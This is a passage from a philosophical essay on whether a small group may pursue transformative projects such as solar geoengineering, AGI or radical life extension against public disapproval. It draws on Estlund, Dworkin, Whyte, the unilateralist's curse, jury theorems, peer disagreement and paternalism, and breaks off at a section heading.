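Reasonable people can disagree about solar geoengineering without either side misreading the science. Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, traces the dispute to what people expect of political actors. If you assume governments will switch to clean energy too slowly to avoid catastrophe, research looks like a feasible way to limit the damage. If you think a rapid and fairly just transition is still possible, the same research seems to divert time and money from safer solutions. Climate models cannot show which assumption about governments is right. Even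 Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) grants that many reasonable people would simply reject pursuing geoengineering.

A dispute over a United Nations paper in May 2026 was similar. According to Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, the UN Environment Programme concluded that the science does not support reflecting sunlight as a viable climate solution, and called for more research. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, thinks the evidence called for precaution instead. In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, the campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an international agreement that more than 600 academics support, welcomes the paper's candour about the risks but rejects its conclusion for similar reasons. Both sides accept that the risks are serious but disagree about what to do next.

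The farmer's objection passes Rawls's filter. People of any religion can understand why someone wants rain, and her worry is reasonable while the forecasts are uncertain. The group has to answer her in terms of crops and compensation. It can't just tell her that mastering the climate is humanity's destiny, because a reasonable person may reject that vision.

A believer who thinks radical life extension is wrong can't have the treatment banned just because she believes God forbids it, since her neighbours may reasonably not share her faith. But the same restriction on reasons applies to the people who want to defeat death. If they proposed to make the treatment compulsory, or to spend most of the health budget on it, they would have to justify this to her without assuming that her religion is false or that a longer life is always better.

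### Qualified points of view

Estlund uses a similar filter but avoids the word "reasonable". He argues that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. He leaves the list of qualified views largely open, and a mistaken view can still qualify. Someone who simply wants to subordinate other people has a disqualified view, so objections that depend on it do not count.

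Some critics think a filter like this excludes too many people. Estlund replies that the alternative is to let every objection, however crazy or vicious, defeat a justification. Someone who believed that black people were a hostile race from another planet could then defeat the case for letting them vote.

Others think the filter admits too many objections, because a false objection shouldn't be able to defeat a true argument. Estlund considers an argument for compulsory Bible study in schools. Suppose Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance. It follows that schools must teach it only if the state may enforce every truth of that importance, and this second premise could be false even if Christianity is true. We can construct a similar argument for AGI:

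1. AGI would benefit everyone.
2. A group may build anything that would benefit everyone, whether or not they agree.
3. Therefore, a group may build AGI whether or not people agree.

Even if an objector is wrong to deny the first premise, proving this doesn't support the second, and the conclusion depends on both.

Estlund's filter is demanding because a qualified objection counts even if nobody has made it, so a company couldn't satisfy it by waiting for its critics to fall silent. But Estlund allows a law to be legitimate despite qualified objections to it, if another justification, such as the procedure that produced the law, is beyond qualified objection. Supporters of AGI could therefore look for a fair decision procedure that every qualified person accepts, and abide by the result, without needing an argument for AGI that all of them accept. A group that decides alone can't justify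 its decision this way because it has no such procedure.

Some refusals need no filter. Estlund points out that a person's refusal of sex is decisive even if the reasons for it are irrational or immoral. The believer's refusal of an injection that would lengthen her own life seems to work the same way, and nobody needs to assess her theology before respecting it. Her objection to other people's injections is not decisive in this way, because a ban would coerce people who want to live longer, and they could raise a qualified objection to it.

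The farmer's objection holds here too. The group's prediction that her rain will be fine is not a justification that every qualified person could accept while competent scientists doubt the models behind it. If the evidence for the forecast became overwhelming, her objection to it might lose its force, though she could still object to how the group had decided.

Estlund's theory has critics. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), he reports that the philosopher David Copp calls one of its key features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus calls the argument for it "very modest". They have a point, since Estlund says he mainly defends the idea against objections. He also leaves the hardest part, deciding which views are qualified, to be settled case by case.

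### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sorts preferences by what they are about. As BLTC Research summarises the distinction, a personal preference concerns what I do or get, and an external preference concerns what other people do or get. Dworkin thinks a government should leave out external preferences when it adds up people's preferences to decide what would be best overall.

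Dworkin imagines a community in which many people adore a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If officials try to satisfy that wish too, Sarah will get more than her share, even though the rules formally treat everyone equally. Likewise, if they count a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less, Jews will get less than their share. Dworkin argues that adding up preferences is appealing because it treats people as equals, so the method undermines itself if it tries to satisfy wishes that some people count for more or less than others. He therefore excludes affectionate external preferences as well as hateful ones.

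He derives from this a right to moral independence, which means that people should not suffer disadvantages, including lost liberties, just because officials or fellow citizens think their ideas about how to live are ignoble or wrong. The right doesn't protect anyone from rules that prevent harm. If pornography caused violent crime, a government could restrict it for that reason, as it could restrict Shakespeare if his plays had the same effect.

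The believer's objection to other people living to 200 is an external preference, so Dworkin would not count it. But she probably has personal preferences too. She may not want to compete for jobs with people who have 150 years of experience, or to pay for their pensions. Dworkin admits that the two kinds of preference are often impossible to separate. For mixed cases, he suggests that a restriction is acceptable if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. That might allow a rule against advertising life extension outside her church, but not a ban on the treatment, because losing a century of life is serious damage.

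The farmer's wish for rain is a personal preference and counts in full. A Londoner who objects on her behalf has an external preference, which doesn't count, however admirable it is. Excluding it takes nothing away from the farmer, because her loss is already in the total. Similarly, a stranger's distress about children not yet born doesn't count as an extra loss, but what happens to those children does count, and the stranger may be the only person who points it out.

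Supporters have external preferences as well. If most of the 10 units each activist gained in the example was delight at the thought of humanity transformed, Dworkin would ignore that delight, and the project could fail even under a rule that counts stakes. The activists also could not use his filter to remove believers from a referendum. Dworkin distinguishes preferences from votes, and says that someone whose vote was discarded might well complain of losing equal power over the decision.

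### Calling the critics unreasonable

A movement could abuse any of these filters. It might count critics as reasonable only if they understand exponential progress and care about future generations, and then conclude that every reasonable person supports the project. Max More advises judging risks by the available science rather than by public fears, and the company could misuse this advice in the same way by deciding which worries are fears.

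Estlund identifies a logical problem that makes this kind of abuse hard to rule out. His requirement applies to itself, so qualified people must accept the rule that says who is qualified. They must therefore recognise one another, and nobody else, as having the power to reject a justification. But many groups could pass this test. His example is the Branch Davidians, a religious sect whose members might each think that Branch Davidians were the right people to have that power. A tight-knit technological movement could pass just as easily. Estlund concludes that general agreement inside the group can't be what makes the rule correct. The rule must also be true, independently of whether the people it qualifies accept it.

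This is the right answer in theory, but a movement will say that its own filter is true. Estlund also disqualifies anyone who rejects the correct account of who is qualified, which sounds like something a sect would say. He prefers the neutral word "qualified" partly because many people we would ordinarily call reasonable may not accept his theory, whereas a movement that calls its critics unreasonable usually means it as an insult.

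Theorists in this tradition have long wanted to get around people's actual refusals. Those who stopped relying on actual consent wanted to legitimise uses of power that go against people's will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. They had good reasons, since no government could survive if everyone had a veto. A small group with a plan for humanity has much less excuse for getting around people's refusals.

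One safeguard is to keep the group from judging objections to its own project. Dworkin suggests something similar for censorship. He thinks it is sometimes permissible for officials to judge whether a book has literary value, but he worries that they could use this to disguise a judgement that the people who enjoy the book are worse people. If that danger is great enough, a society might forbid officials to judge literary value at all.

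It also helps to discount some objections without disqualifying the people who make them. The view that edited children would be less than human should carry no weight, but if someone who holds it also says the editing might cause cancer, the clinic still has to answer her.

### How strongly people feel

Even after filtering, some objections are much stronger than others. Waldron reports in *A Majority in the Lifeboat* that Dworkin saw no legitimacy in majority support in itself, because having more supporters doesn't make an option right. Weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake helps in some cases, but it doesn't always protect a minority.

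Suppose a country of 10 million people considers a cooling programme that would affect nobody else. It would give 9.9 million of them slightly milder summers, worth 1 unit each, and ruin 100,000 farmers, who would lose 50 units each. The gains come to 9.9 million and the losses to 5 million, so the programme passes whether we count the people on each side or compare total gains and losses. If each farmer lost 100 units, the losses would be 10 million and the programme would fail the second test, but it would pass again if the country had 200,000 more people who liked mild summers. It seems wrong for a farmer's livelihood to depend on how many other people like mild summers.

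In such a case the minority should usually prevail if it would lose something basic that money can't replace, especially if the majority could get most of the benefit in another way. If money can replace the loss, the majority may have a good case for going ahead, provided that it compensates the minority. If each farmer loses 50, the people who enjoyed the milder summers could fully compensate the farmers with about half of what they gained. If they refuse, they have little basis for calling the farmers' objection selfish.

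If the farmers were instead 100,000 believers who would be just as miserable because other people were living to 200, the mildly favourable majority should prevail. The believers' distress is real, but it comes from a view about how others should live, and giving it full weight would let any group control its neighbours by being upset enough. A minority that would be forced to take the treatment, or that would lose its pensions to pay for it, would have a far stronger claim.

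Sometimes a minority strongly favours a project that the majority mildly opposes. If dying patients want a treatment that affects only the people who take it, a majority that finds it distasteful should let them have it. The patients' claim is weaker if they can benefit only by putting others at risk, because they are then asking for more than to be left alone.

Strong feelings are also a poor measure of what people stand to lose. Anyone can claim to be devastated, and someone who has had bad luck all her life may barely complain about more of it. A group should therefore find out how its project would affect people who say little, particularly if every previous decision has gone against them.

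### "Earned consent"

An objection's weight may depend on what the objector has done, as well as on the objection's content and what the objector stands to lose. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that others may override a refusal of solar geoengineering when the people refusing are primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis. They are responding to critics who insist that nobody may proceed without consent from states and their citizens.

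The idea is plausible in simple cases. A factory owner who has poisoned a river for years might then forbid the town downstream to treat the water. His objection may be sincere, but it would be odd to give him the same veto as the people he poisoned.

"Primary contributor" is harder to define for countries than for factories. China emits the most carbon dioxide now, but the United States has emitted the most over time. Some small oil-producing states emit far more per person than either. The choice of measure determines which country's refusal loses its force. It is also unclear why a citizen should lose her say because of her government's record. An American child has contributed almost nothing to climate change, and a poor American has contributed much less than a rich one.

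Overriding a refusal also doesn't give anyone the right to act. If the factory owner loses his veto, the town's residents still have to agree on a treatment, and a passing salesman has no right to pour chemicals into the river. A start-up in a high-emitting country would find this argument especially hard to use, because its own country is one of those whose authority the argument reduces.

Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* imagines a coalition of states that would partly fill this gap. The coalition would start geoengineering only if the rich world broke its promises and a majority of the participating states approved. The essay admits that the coalition is fanciful, but uses it to challenge the idea that everyone shares a common fate, which it finds in the Oxford Principles and their call for consent.

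The argument from emissions also depends on who is refusing. Church reports that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. Europe has a long history of heavy emissions, so Pacaol and Tumulak's argument might well apply to its refusal. But Church also reports that African ministers have made a series of decisions in favour of a non-use agreement, and that support is growing among small island states in the Pacific. These countries have emitted very little and face some of the worst damage. If emitting a lot weakens a refusal, their refusals should be among the strongest, and the argument gives no reason to override them.

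Even if the heaviest emitters lose their veto, they keep some claim to protection against harm. If the rain failed after a group dimmed the sun, and a farmer in Kansas lost her crop, the group would owe her an explanation and probably compensation, however much her country had emitted.

### Consent under conditions nobody agreed to

Pacaol and Tumulak argue that the history of emissions gives some people's refusals less weight. Whyte, drawing on the history of colonialism, doubts that it makes much sense to ask whether Indigenous peoples consent to geoengineering, given how little power they have to refuse it and how they came to need a remedy.

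Their lack of power is partly institutional. Indigenous peoples are not members of the United Nations. When Whyte wrote, the United States recognised the political sovereignty of 573 tribes but left out many other peoples. It had also pressed some of the recognised tribes to adopt governments that suited mining and drilling. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples includes a right to free, prior and informed consent, but Whyte doubts that most states could put it into practice. The United States and Canada consult Indigenous peoples but give them no veto. Governments have dismissed stronger policies as politically unrealistic, since Indigenous peoples are rarely numerous enough to sway national elections. A group that consults people under these arrangements can truthfully report that it asked them, even though they could not have stopped the project.

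Whyte's deeper objection is to the conditions that made geoengineering an issue. He argues that the fossil fuel industry grew largely on land taken from Indigenous peoples, and that laws derived from that period still make them vulnerable to climate change. He quotes an Alaska Native who says that 85% of the communities there are coastal, and that the Bureau of Indian Affairs put many of them on navigable waters so that barges could deliver freight. People there used to move with the seasons and would probably not have chosen to live by the water permanently. If a village like this accepted solar geoengineering to avoid flooding, it would be choosing between dangers that others had created.

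Whyte acknowledges that everyone consents under conditions they didn't choose, but he replies that the conditions he describes are ones of domination, which were not designed to support Indigenous well-being or self-determination. He doesn't give a general rule for when background conditions undermine consent. One plausible rule is that an agreement counts for less when the people asking for it helped make it so hard to refuse, or still benefit from what made it hard. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Whyte cites, considers it a special kind of wrong to drive others to desperation and force a tragic choice on them.

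Whyte also objects to treating geoengineering as a separate topic. Indigenous peoples have asked governments for decades to honour treaties and return land, and he thinks these reforms would help them adapt to climate change. A consultation that asks only about particles in the upper atmosphere leaves those proposals out. In the table's terms, such a consultation offers safety to people whose complaint is about a way of life and never having had a say.

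A serious reply to this draws on Joshua Horton and David Keith, whom Whyte discusses. They argue that there is an obligation to research solar geoengineering for the sake of developing countries, which would otherwise suffer most from emissions that made others rich. Land reform could take generations, and people whose village floods next year may want whatever help is available now. It would also be insulting to tell people that their history of oppression makes their agreement worthless.

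Whyte allows that Indigenous peoples differ in their views of geoengineering. In 2009 the Anchorage Declaration called it a "false solution", while a 2012 report for the Convention on Biological Diversity found that some communities thought modelling and laboratory research could be useful. The village council of Old Massett, in the Haida Gwaii islands off Canada's west coast, took part in an experiment that fertilised the ocean while salmon runs were declining. Whyte warns against treating one people's participation as an endorsement by others, or even as that people's endorsement of geoengineering in general.

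Perhaps the best way to respect both points is to give refusal more weight than acceptance when people have few good options. They may accept only because the alternatives are worse, so a group should be slow to call their acceptance a mandate. Their refusal is much harder to dismiss, because they are turning down help they may badly need.

Pacaol and Tumulak's argument has a problem if we apply it to whole countries. The United States is a primary contributor to climate change on almost any measure, so on their argument others could override its refusal. But this would also override the refusal of the Indigenous peoples who live there, who did little to cause the emissions and never agreed to the government whose record would count against them.

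## Disapproval as evidence that the project is mistaken

A group should answer its opponents even when they are wrong, but it should also consider that they may be right. If nine out of ten engineers who inspect a bridge think it will collapse, the tenth should hesitate to drive across it, however carefully he did his own calculations. A small group with a plan for humanity is often in the same position, because its members think the project is good and most people with an opinion don't. That disagreement is a reason for the members to check their reasoning again.

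### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful project can go ahead even when everyone involved means well and almost everyone judges it correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing particles. Each nation considers the idea separately, and nineteen decide against it. One thinks the benefits exceed the harms and releases the particles, which cools the planet.

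Bostrom and his co-authors describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several agents can each do something alone that would affect everyone. Nobody knows the action's true value, which may be negative, so each agent makes an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. All of them care about the common good, and each acts only if her own estimate is positive. One positive estimate is enough for the action to happen, so the most optimistic agent decides for all the others.

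Suppose each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

If p is 10% and there are ten agents, P is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If the same ten people held a majority vote, at least six of them would have to make the mistake together, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same faulty climate model, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10%.

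The curse is older than modern technology. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it was the landowner Thomas Austin who imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse is an argument against giving everyone a veto as well as against acting alone. If ten people can each veto a project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, there is a 65% chance that someone will block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution.

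### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the bias. People could start by sharing their data and reasoning, which sometimes resolves the disagreement. But they may still disagree after reading the same reports, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.

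An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, someone planning to dim the sun could ask what she should believe if she turned out to be the only one of ten who thought it a good idea. The necessary caution grows quickly with the number of agents. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if her estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 with two agents and above 1 with four, where 1 is the typical size of an error.

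Most people can't do this calculation for a real decision, so a simpler remedy is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. More sensible options are to obey laws that prevent people from acting alone or to hold a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

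Bostrom and his co-authors themselves note a flaw in holding a vote only among those able to act. Some people would have the means to build the technology if they hadn't decided years ago that it was a bad idea, so leaving them out removes many of the sceptics. A vote among AI companies on whether to build AGI would mostly count people who had already decided in favour.

### Dissenters who were right

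One objection to a rule against acting alone is that it would have stopped people we now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so he would have lost a hypothetical vote among them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, gives Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman as further examples, and quotes a 2013 draft in which Bostrom and his co-authors admitted that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

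"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures. It also allows that such people may have done more good than harm overall, because past societies were too deferential and the curse, which makes unilateral action too common, partly offset that deference. A vote that included the public might have supported Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers.

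Unlike a company that releases AGI, Galileo and Ellsberg also left other people free to decide how to respond to what they published. Astronomers could check Galileo's claims and reject them. Ellsberg couldn't take the papers back, but Americans could read them and decide what to do about the war. Their cases are good reasons to protect people who publish unpopular ideas, but much weaker reasons to let anyone impose an unpopular technology.

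Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, thinks the argument is correct but often matters less in practice than it seems. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he points out that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing can catch the dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who are more optimistic than everyone else, and most of them simply fail. He would worry about the curse where society has no such protection: when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, when regulation is weak and when the technology is new. He thinks future AI meets all three conditions. Competition can make things worse, since developers who distrust their rivals' safety may have the strongest reason to hurry, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

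The model also assumes that everyone has the same aims. Ellsberg's colleagues had worked on the war, and some probably wanted to protect themselves, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would harm the country. Similarly, law firms' opposition to an AI that drafts contracts would be weak evidence that the AI would be bad for their clients.

The simple calculation also ignores differences in competence. If one of the ten agents is a climate scientist and the other nine are dentists, a majority vote discards the best information they have. This is a good reason not to defer to everyone equally, but it is also an easy excuse, because every group will think it is the more competent one.

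### What a majority can know

Most of the public can't build AGI or dim the sun, so they are not among the agents in this model. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 suggests that their opinion could still be very good evidence. The theorem applies to voters choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows.

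Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter. With 17 such voters, the majority is right more than 80% of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, a group of 1,771 can do as well.

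Taken literally, the theorem would make opinion polls very strong evidence. If 580 of 1,000 such voters, each right only 51% of the time, rejected a project and the rest supported it, someone who began undecided should put the odds that the project was a mistake at about 600 to 1. Nobody trusts real polls this much, and both of the theorem's conditions are doubtful for a transformative technology.

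The theorem supports the majority's judgment only if voters do better than chance. On an unfamiliar technical question, such as whether certain particles would damage the ozone layer, many people will guess, and a misleading news story could make them do worse than chance. If 17 voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority will be right less than 20% of the time, and adding more such voters makes it less reliable.

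Voters' errors also have to be independent, and a secret ballot isn't enough to ensure that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence. Suppose ten million voters each copy one of three broadcasters, which have equal audiences and are each independently right 60% of the time. The vote will be right 64.8% of the time, the same as if only three people had voted.

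These failures make a hostile majority weaker evidence against the project, but they don't make it evidence in favour. They also affect the group itself. A thousand AI researchers who read the same forums and attend the same conferences may be worth only a few independent opinions. By the same reasoning, a group should worry most when people independently reach the same objection. If farmers, insurers and atmospheric chemists separately decide that a cooling programme is too dangerous, they are unlikely to have been misled by the same source.

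### Disagreement between equals

The number of critics matters less if the group has good reason to think it knows better than they do. Philosophers have studied the case where it has no such reason, asking how much you should change your mind when an epistemic peer disagrees with you. Matheson's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* defines epistemic peers on a question as people who are equally likely to be right about it.

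Adam Elga and David Christensen think you should give a peer's judgement as much weight as your own, or nearly as much. If you and a friend with equally good eyesight watch the end of a horse race, you might think Horse A won while she thinks Horse B did. If you stay 70% sure that you are right, and do the same after every later disagreement, you will eventually conclude that you are the better judge, even though you have learned only that the two of you often disagree.

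Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this ignores the original evidence. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to a colleague, who says it is unsound. Because the proof is in fact sound, it remains a very strong reason to believe the conjecture, so she shouldn't move halfway to her colleague's view. But if everyone in the mathematical community examines the proof and independently rejects it, even Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain.

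The equal weight view also implies that its own supporters should lose confidence in it, because some of their peers reject it (Weatherson, 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*). But a group facing widespread disapproval doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that disagreement from many independent peers should lower its confidence. It does need to know whether the public are its peers, which depends on the question they disagree about.

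On technical questions, members of the public usually aren't the experts' peers, so an atmospheric chemist needn't revise her view of the ozone layer because of a poll. But she should give full weight to the doubts of other chemists, including those who don't work for the group. Some questions only look technical. An engineer is no better placed than a historian, or than many voters, to judge whether governments could keep a programme to cool the planet running through a war.

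A group has much less reason to think it knows better about values, because building neural networks doesn't teach anyone whether a world without work would be a good one. Elga's theory could still let the group give less weight to disapproval based on values. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann already thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and many related matters. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth her peer on abortion and needn't give her view equal weight. This may be reasonable between two friends, but it is far too convenient for a group that wants to change everyone's life, because the group would count as peers mostly people who already share its outlook.

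Some philosophers doubt that questions of value have correct answers. If these questions have none, a majority's view can't be evidence of the correct one, but the group can't claim to have found it either.

People generally know more about their own lives than the group does. A translator knows what her work means to her better than an AI company could learn from any survey of productivity. She can still be wrong about how she will feel in the future, since psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how long they will stay upset after a change. The company might therefore doubt that she would be miserable for the rest of her life, but it has little basis for doubting that she would lose something she values.

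### Attachment to the present

Technological movements attribute disapproval to unfamiliarity and bias. Many people who reject superintelligence have thought about it only while answering a poll, and new things often seem alarming until people get used to them. People may also prefer the present simply because it is the present, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

There is good evidence for this bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study in which researchers asked Californians to choose among six combinations of price and reliability for their electricity. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it, and 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% wanted to keep what they had, and only 6% would pay more for the reliable service. Some customers may have had good reasons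 for their choice, but it is hard to believe that most people in both groups already happened to have the option that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord propose testing for status quo bias by asking people who think increasing something would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is about the best one. That could be true, but it would be a surprising coincidence, so they should be able to explain it. If they can't, they may just be attached to the way things are.

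Bostrom and Ord apply the test to an objection in *Beyond Therapy*, a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The council worried that a much longer life, with its end out of sight, might be worth less. It saw that this might be a reason to undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It said it would not favour doing so, but also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and then dropped the subject. They think the council owed readers an explanation of why both longer and shorter lives would be worse.

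A second version of the test is harder for the council to answer. Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy lives, and a drug that slows ageing would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would want to take the drug. Years later the pollution clears, and people who have taken the drug can expect to live longer than we do. Should they take up heavy smoking to return to a normal lifespan? If that seems absurd, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't take the drug now.

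This is a strong argument for a few more healthy years but less convincing for living to 200. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. So the council could consistently welcome a lifespan of 90 and fear one of 200.

The test also covers only the overall consequences of a change. A believer who thinks God sets the length of a life can't fail it, and neither can someone who objects that nobody asked her, because neither is making a claim about consequences. Even people who do object to the consequences may have a good reason to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord mention transition costs and the risk of a large loss, and many opponents of AGI fear such a loss.

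Some disapproval of AI passes the test easily. The Americans who told pollsters that AI was developing too fast would presumably prefer a slower pace, so they aren't claiming that the present one is ideal. Those who thought the pace was about right have more to justify, because they favor it over both a slower and a faster one.

### The same scrutiny for the group

A movement that looks for biases in its critics should also look for its own. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that people accused of a bias against novelty can accuse enthusiasts of a bias in favour of it. There are also more specific reasons to doubt a group's confidence in its project.

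The unilateralist's curse can occur without selfishness, but selfishness makes it worse. If the prospect of wealth raised each of ten agents' chance of wrongly approving a harmful act from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one would go ahead would rise from 65% to 89%. Ambition and loyalty can have a similar effect. Armstrong recalls that scientists whose flu virus experiments risked an escape or misuse by terrorists tended to answer critics with internal reviews and reviews by researchers with similar priorities. He thinks it was natural for them to defend their own area of research, but that they should have taken more care.

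Unusual moral views could also explain why a group is confident when the public is not. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, alleges that many people at AI companies lean toward utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total wellbeing. If AI systems could be conscious and much happier than people, utilitarianism might imply giving them nearly all the world's resources, or even replacing humanity with them. The essay argues that the great majority of the public rejects this worldview, and that letting it guide AI development would be profoundly undemocratic.

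The essay gives weak evidence for its accusation. It lists shared houses, marriages and links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These are poor evidence of what anyone thinks about human extinction, and the essay grants that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, and a proper survey of the companies' staff would be much more informative.

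A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Someone who gives great weight to trillions of happy future minds may accept a risk to people alive today that most of those people would refuse. She needn't want anyone to die, and she may even be right about ethics, since unpopular moral views sometimes are. But her confidence that the risk is worth taking would depend partly on values the public doesn't share, so it would be weak evidence that the risk is worth taking by the public's standards.

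Self-selection is probably the most serious problem, because it can mislead a group whose members are honest and have ordinary values. Suppose 1,000 engineers consider working on a harmful technology, and 10% wrongly conclude that it is good. Those 100 start the companies, and the other 900 work elsewhere. A visitor to the industry will meet 100 intelligent people who all believe in the project. Their agreement may impress both her and them, but they all agree only because the engineers who disagreed are not there.

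A group in this position should talk to some of the other 900. They understand the technology better than most of the public, and their wealth and reputations don't depend on it. Some will have stayed away because of the salary or the commute, but those who thought the project was a mistake can tell the group why.

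## Paternalism toward the unconvinced

A group may talk to the engineers who stayed away, check its own reasoning and still believe its technology would improve nearly everyone's life, including the lives of people who don't want it. If the group goes ahead, some of those people will call it paternalistic. The charge is true of fewer projects than it seems, and it is also true of some attempts to ban a technology.

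### What makes an action paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, not to be confused with Ronald Dworkin, gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A group acts paternalistically toward a person if:

- it interferes with her liberty or autonomy,
- it does so without her consent, and
- it does so only because it believes this will be good for her.

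A transformative project easily meets the condition that the person affected has not consented. She doesn't have to refuse, and Dworkin allows that she may not know what is happening to her. A company can therefore be paternalistic toward people who have never heard of it, as well as toward the unconvinced.

Interference is harder to establish. Dworkin's clear cases include threatening force, lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. A company that hid its estimate of the risk of extinction to spare people the worry would qualify. He is less sure about a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what freedom he or she has lost. Many effects of AGI would be similar. If a translator loses her customers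 to AGI, nobody has forbidden her to translate. Solar geoengineering looks more like interference, because people lose the option of living under an unaltered sky. But a company that only sells a life-extending drug doesn't interfere with anyone who declines to buy it.

Most projects fail the condition about motive, which requires acting only for the good of the people affected. AI companies also want profits, prestige and a lead over their rivals. Endangering people to get rich isn't paternalistic, though it may be worse than paternalism.

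### Whose good the project is for

Whether a group with benevolent motives is paternalistic depends partly on whom it wants to benefit. The founders of a cooling programme might believe that farmers who oppose it would be better off under it, and that belief could make the programme paternalistic toward those farmers. It would not be paternalistic toward them if the founders wanted only to help other farmers who are asking for it, or to protect villages that rising seas would flood.

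Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, gives the example of someone who removes the sleeping pills from a shared home because one resident is suicidal. This is paternalistic toward that resident. The other resident, who sometimes has trouble sleeping, loses the pills too, but Grill calls this a sort of collateral damage. If a group cooled the planet to save the villages, a farmer who lost her rain would be in the poor sleeper's position, and her complaint would be serious but would not be about paternalism.

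Grill also thinks interference with a person is paternalistic only if she benefits from that interference, and not just from interference with other people. He imagines three people in a ring, each of whom wants to punch the next. Someone who separates them restrains and protects all three, but isn't paternalistic, because each benefits only from the restraint on someone else. A treaty that stopped each country from dimming the sun on its own would be similar. A government might resent the limit on its freedom, but the treaty would mainly protect it from the others.

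Real motives are mixed, especially in groups. A founder may want to protect sceptics from their own mistakes, while an investor wants a return and an engineer wants an interesting problem. Philosophers disagree about whether benevolence must be the only reason for an action, the main reason or just one of several for the action to count as paternalistic. Peter de Marneffe requires benevolence to be part of both the motive and the justification. Grill finds it more natural to classify the reasons rather than the action as a whole. On this approach, the founder's reason would be paternalistic but the investor's would not.

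Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, treats opposition to paternalism as a filter that stops certain facts from counting as reasons. This suggests a practical test, in which a group leaves out every benefit it would force on people who don't want it and checks whether its remaining reasons still justify going ahead.

In the earlier example of a country of 10 million, the project passes this test if each supporter gains 10 units, but fails if each gains only 2, because the total gain is less than what the 4.5 million opponents lose. The activists might insist that the opponents are mistaken and would gain 3 units each, which would put the project 17.5 million units ahead. Their case would then depend entirely on knowing what is good for 4.5 million people better than those people do.

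### Treating people as poor judges

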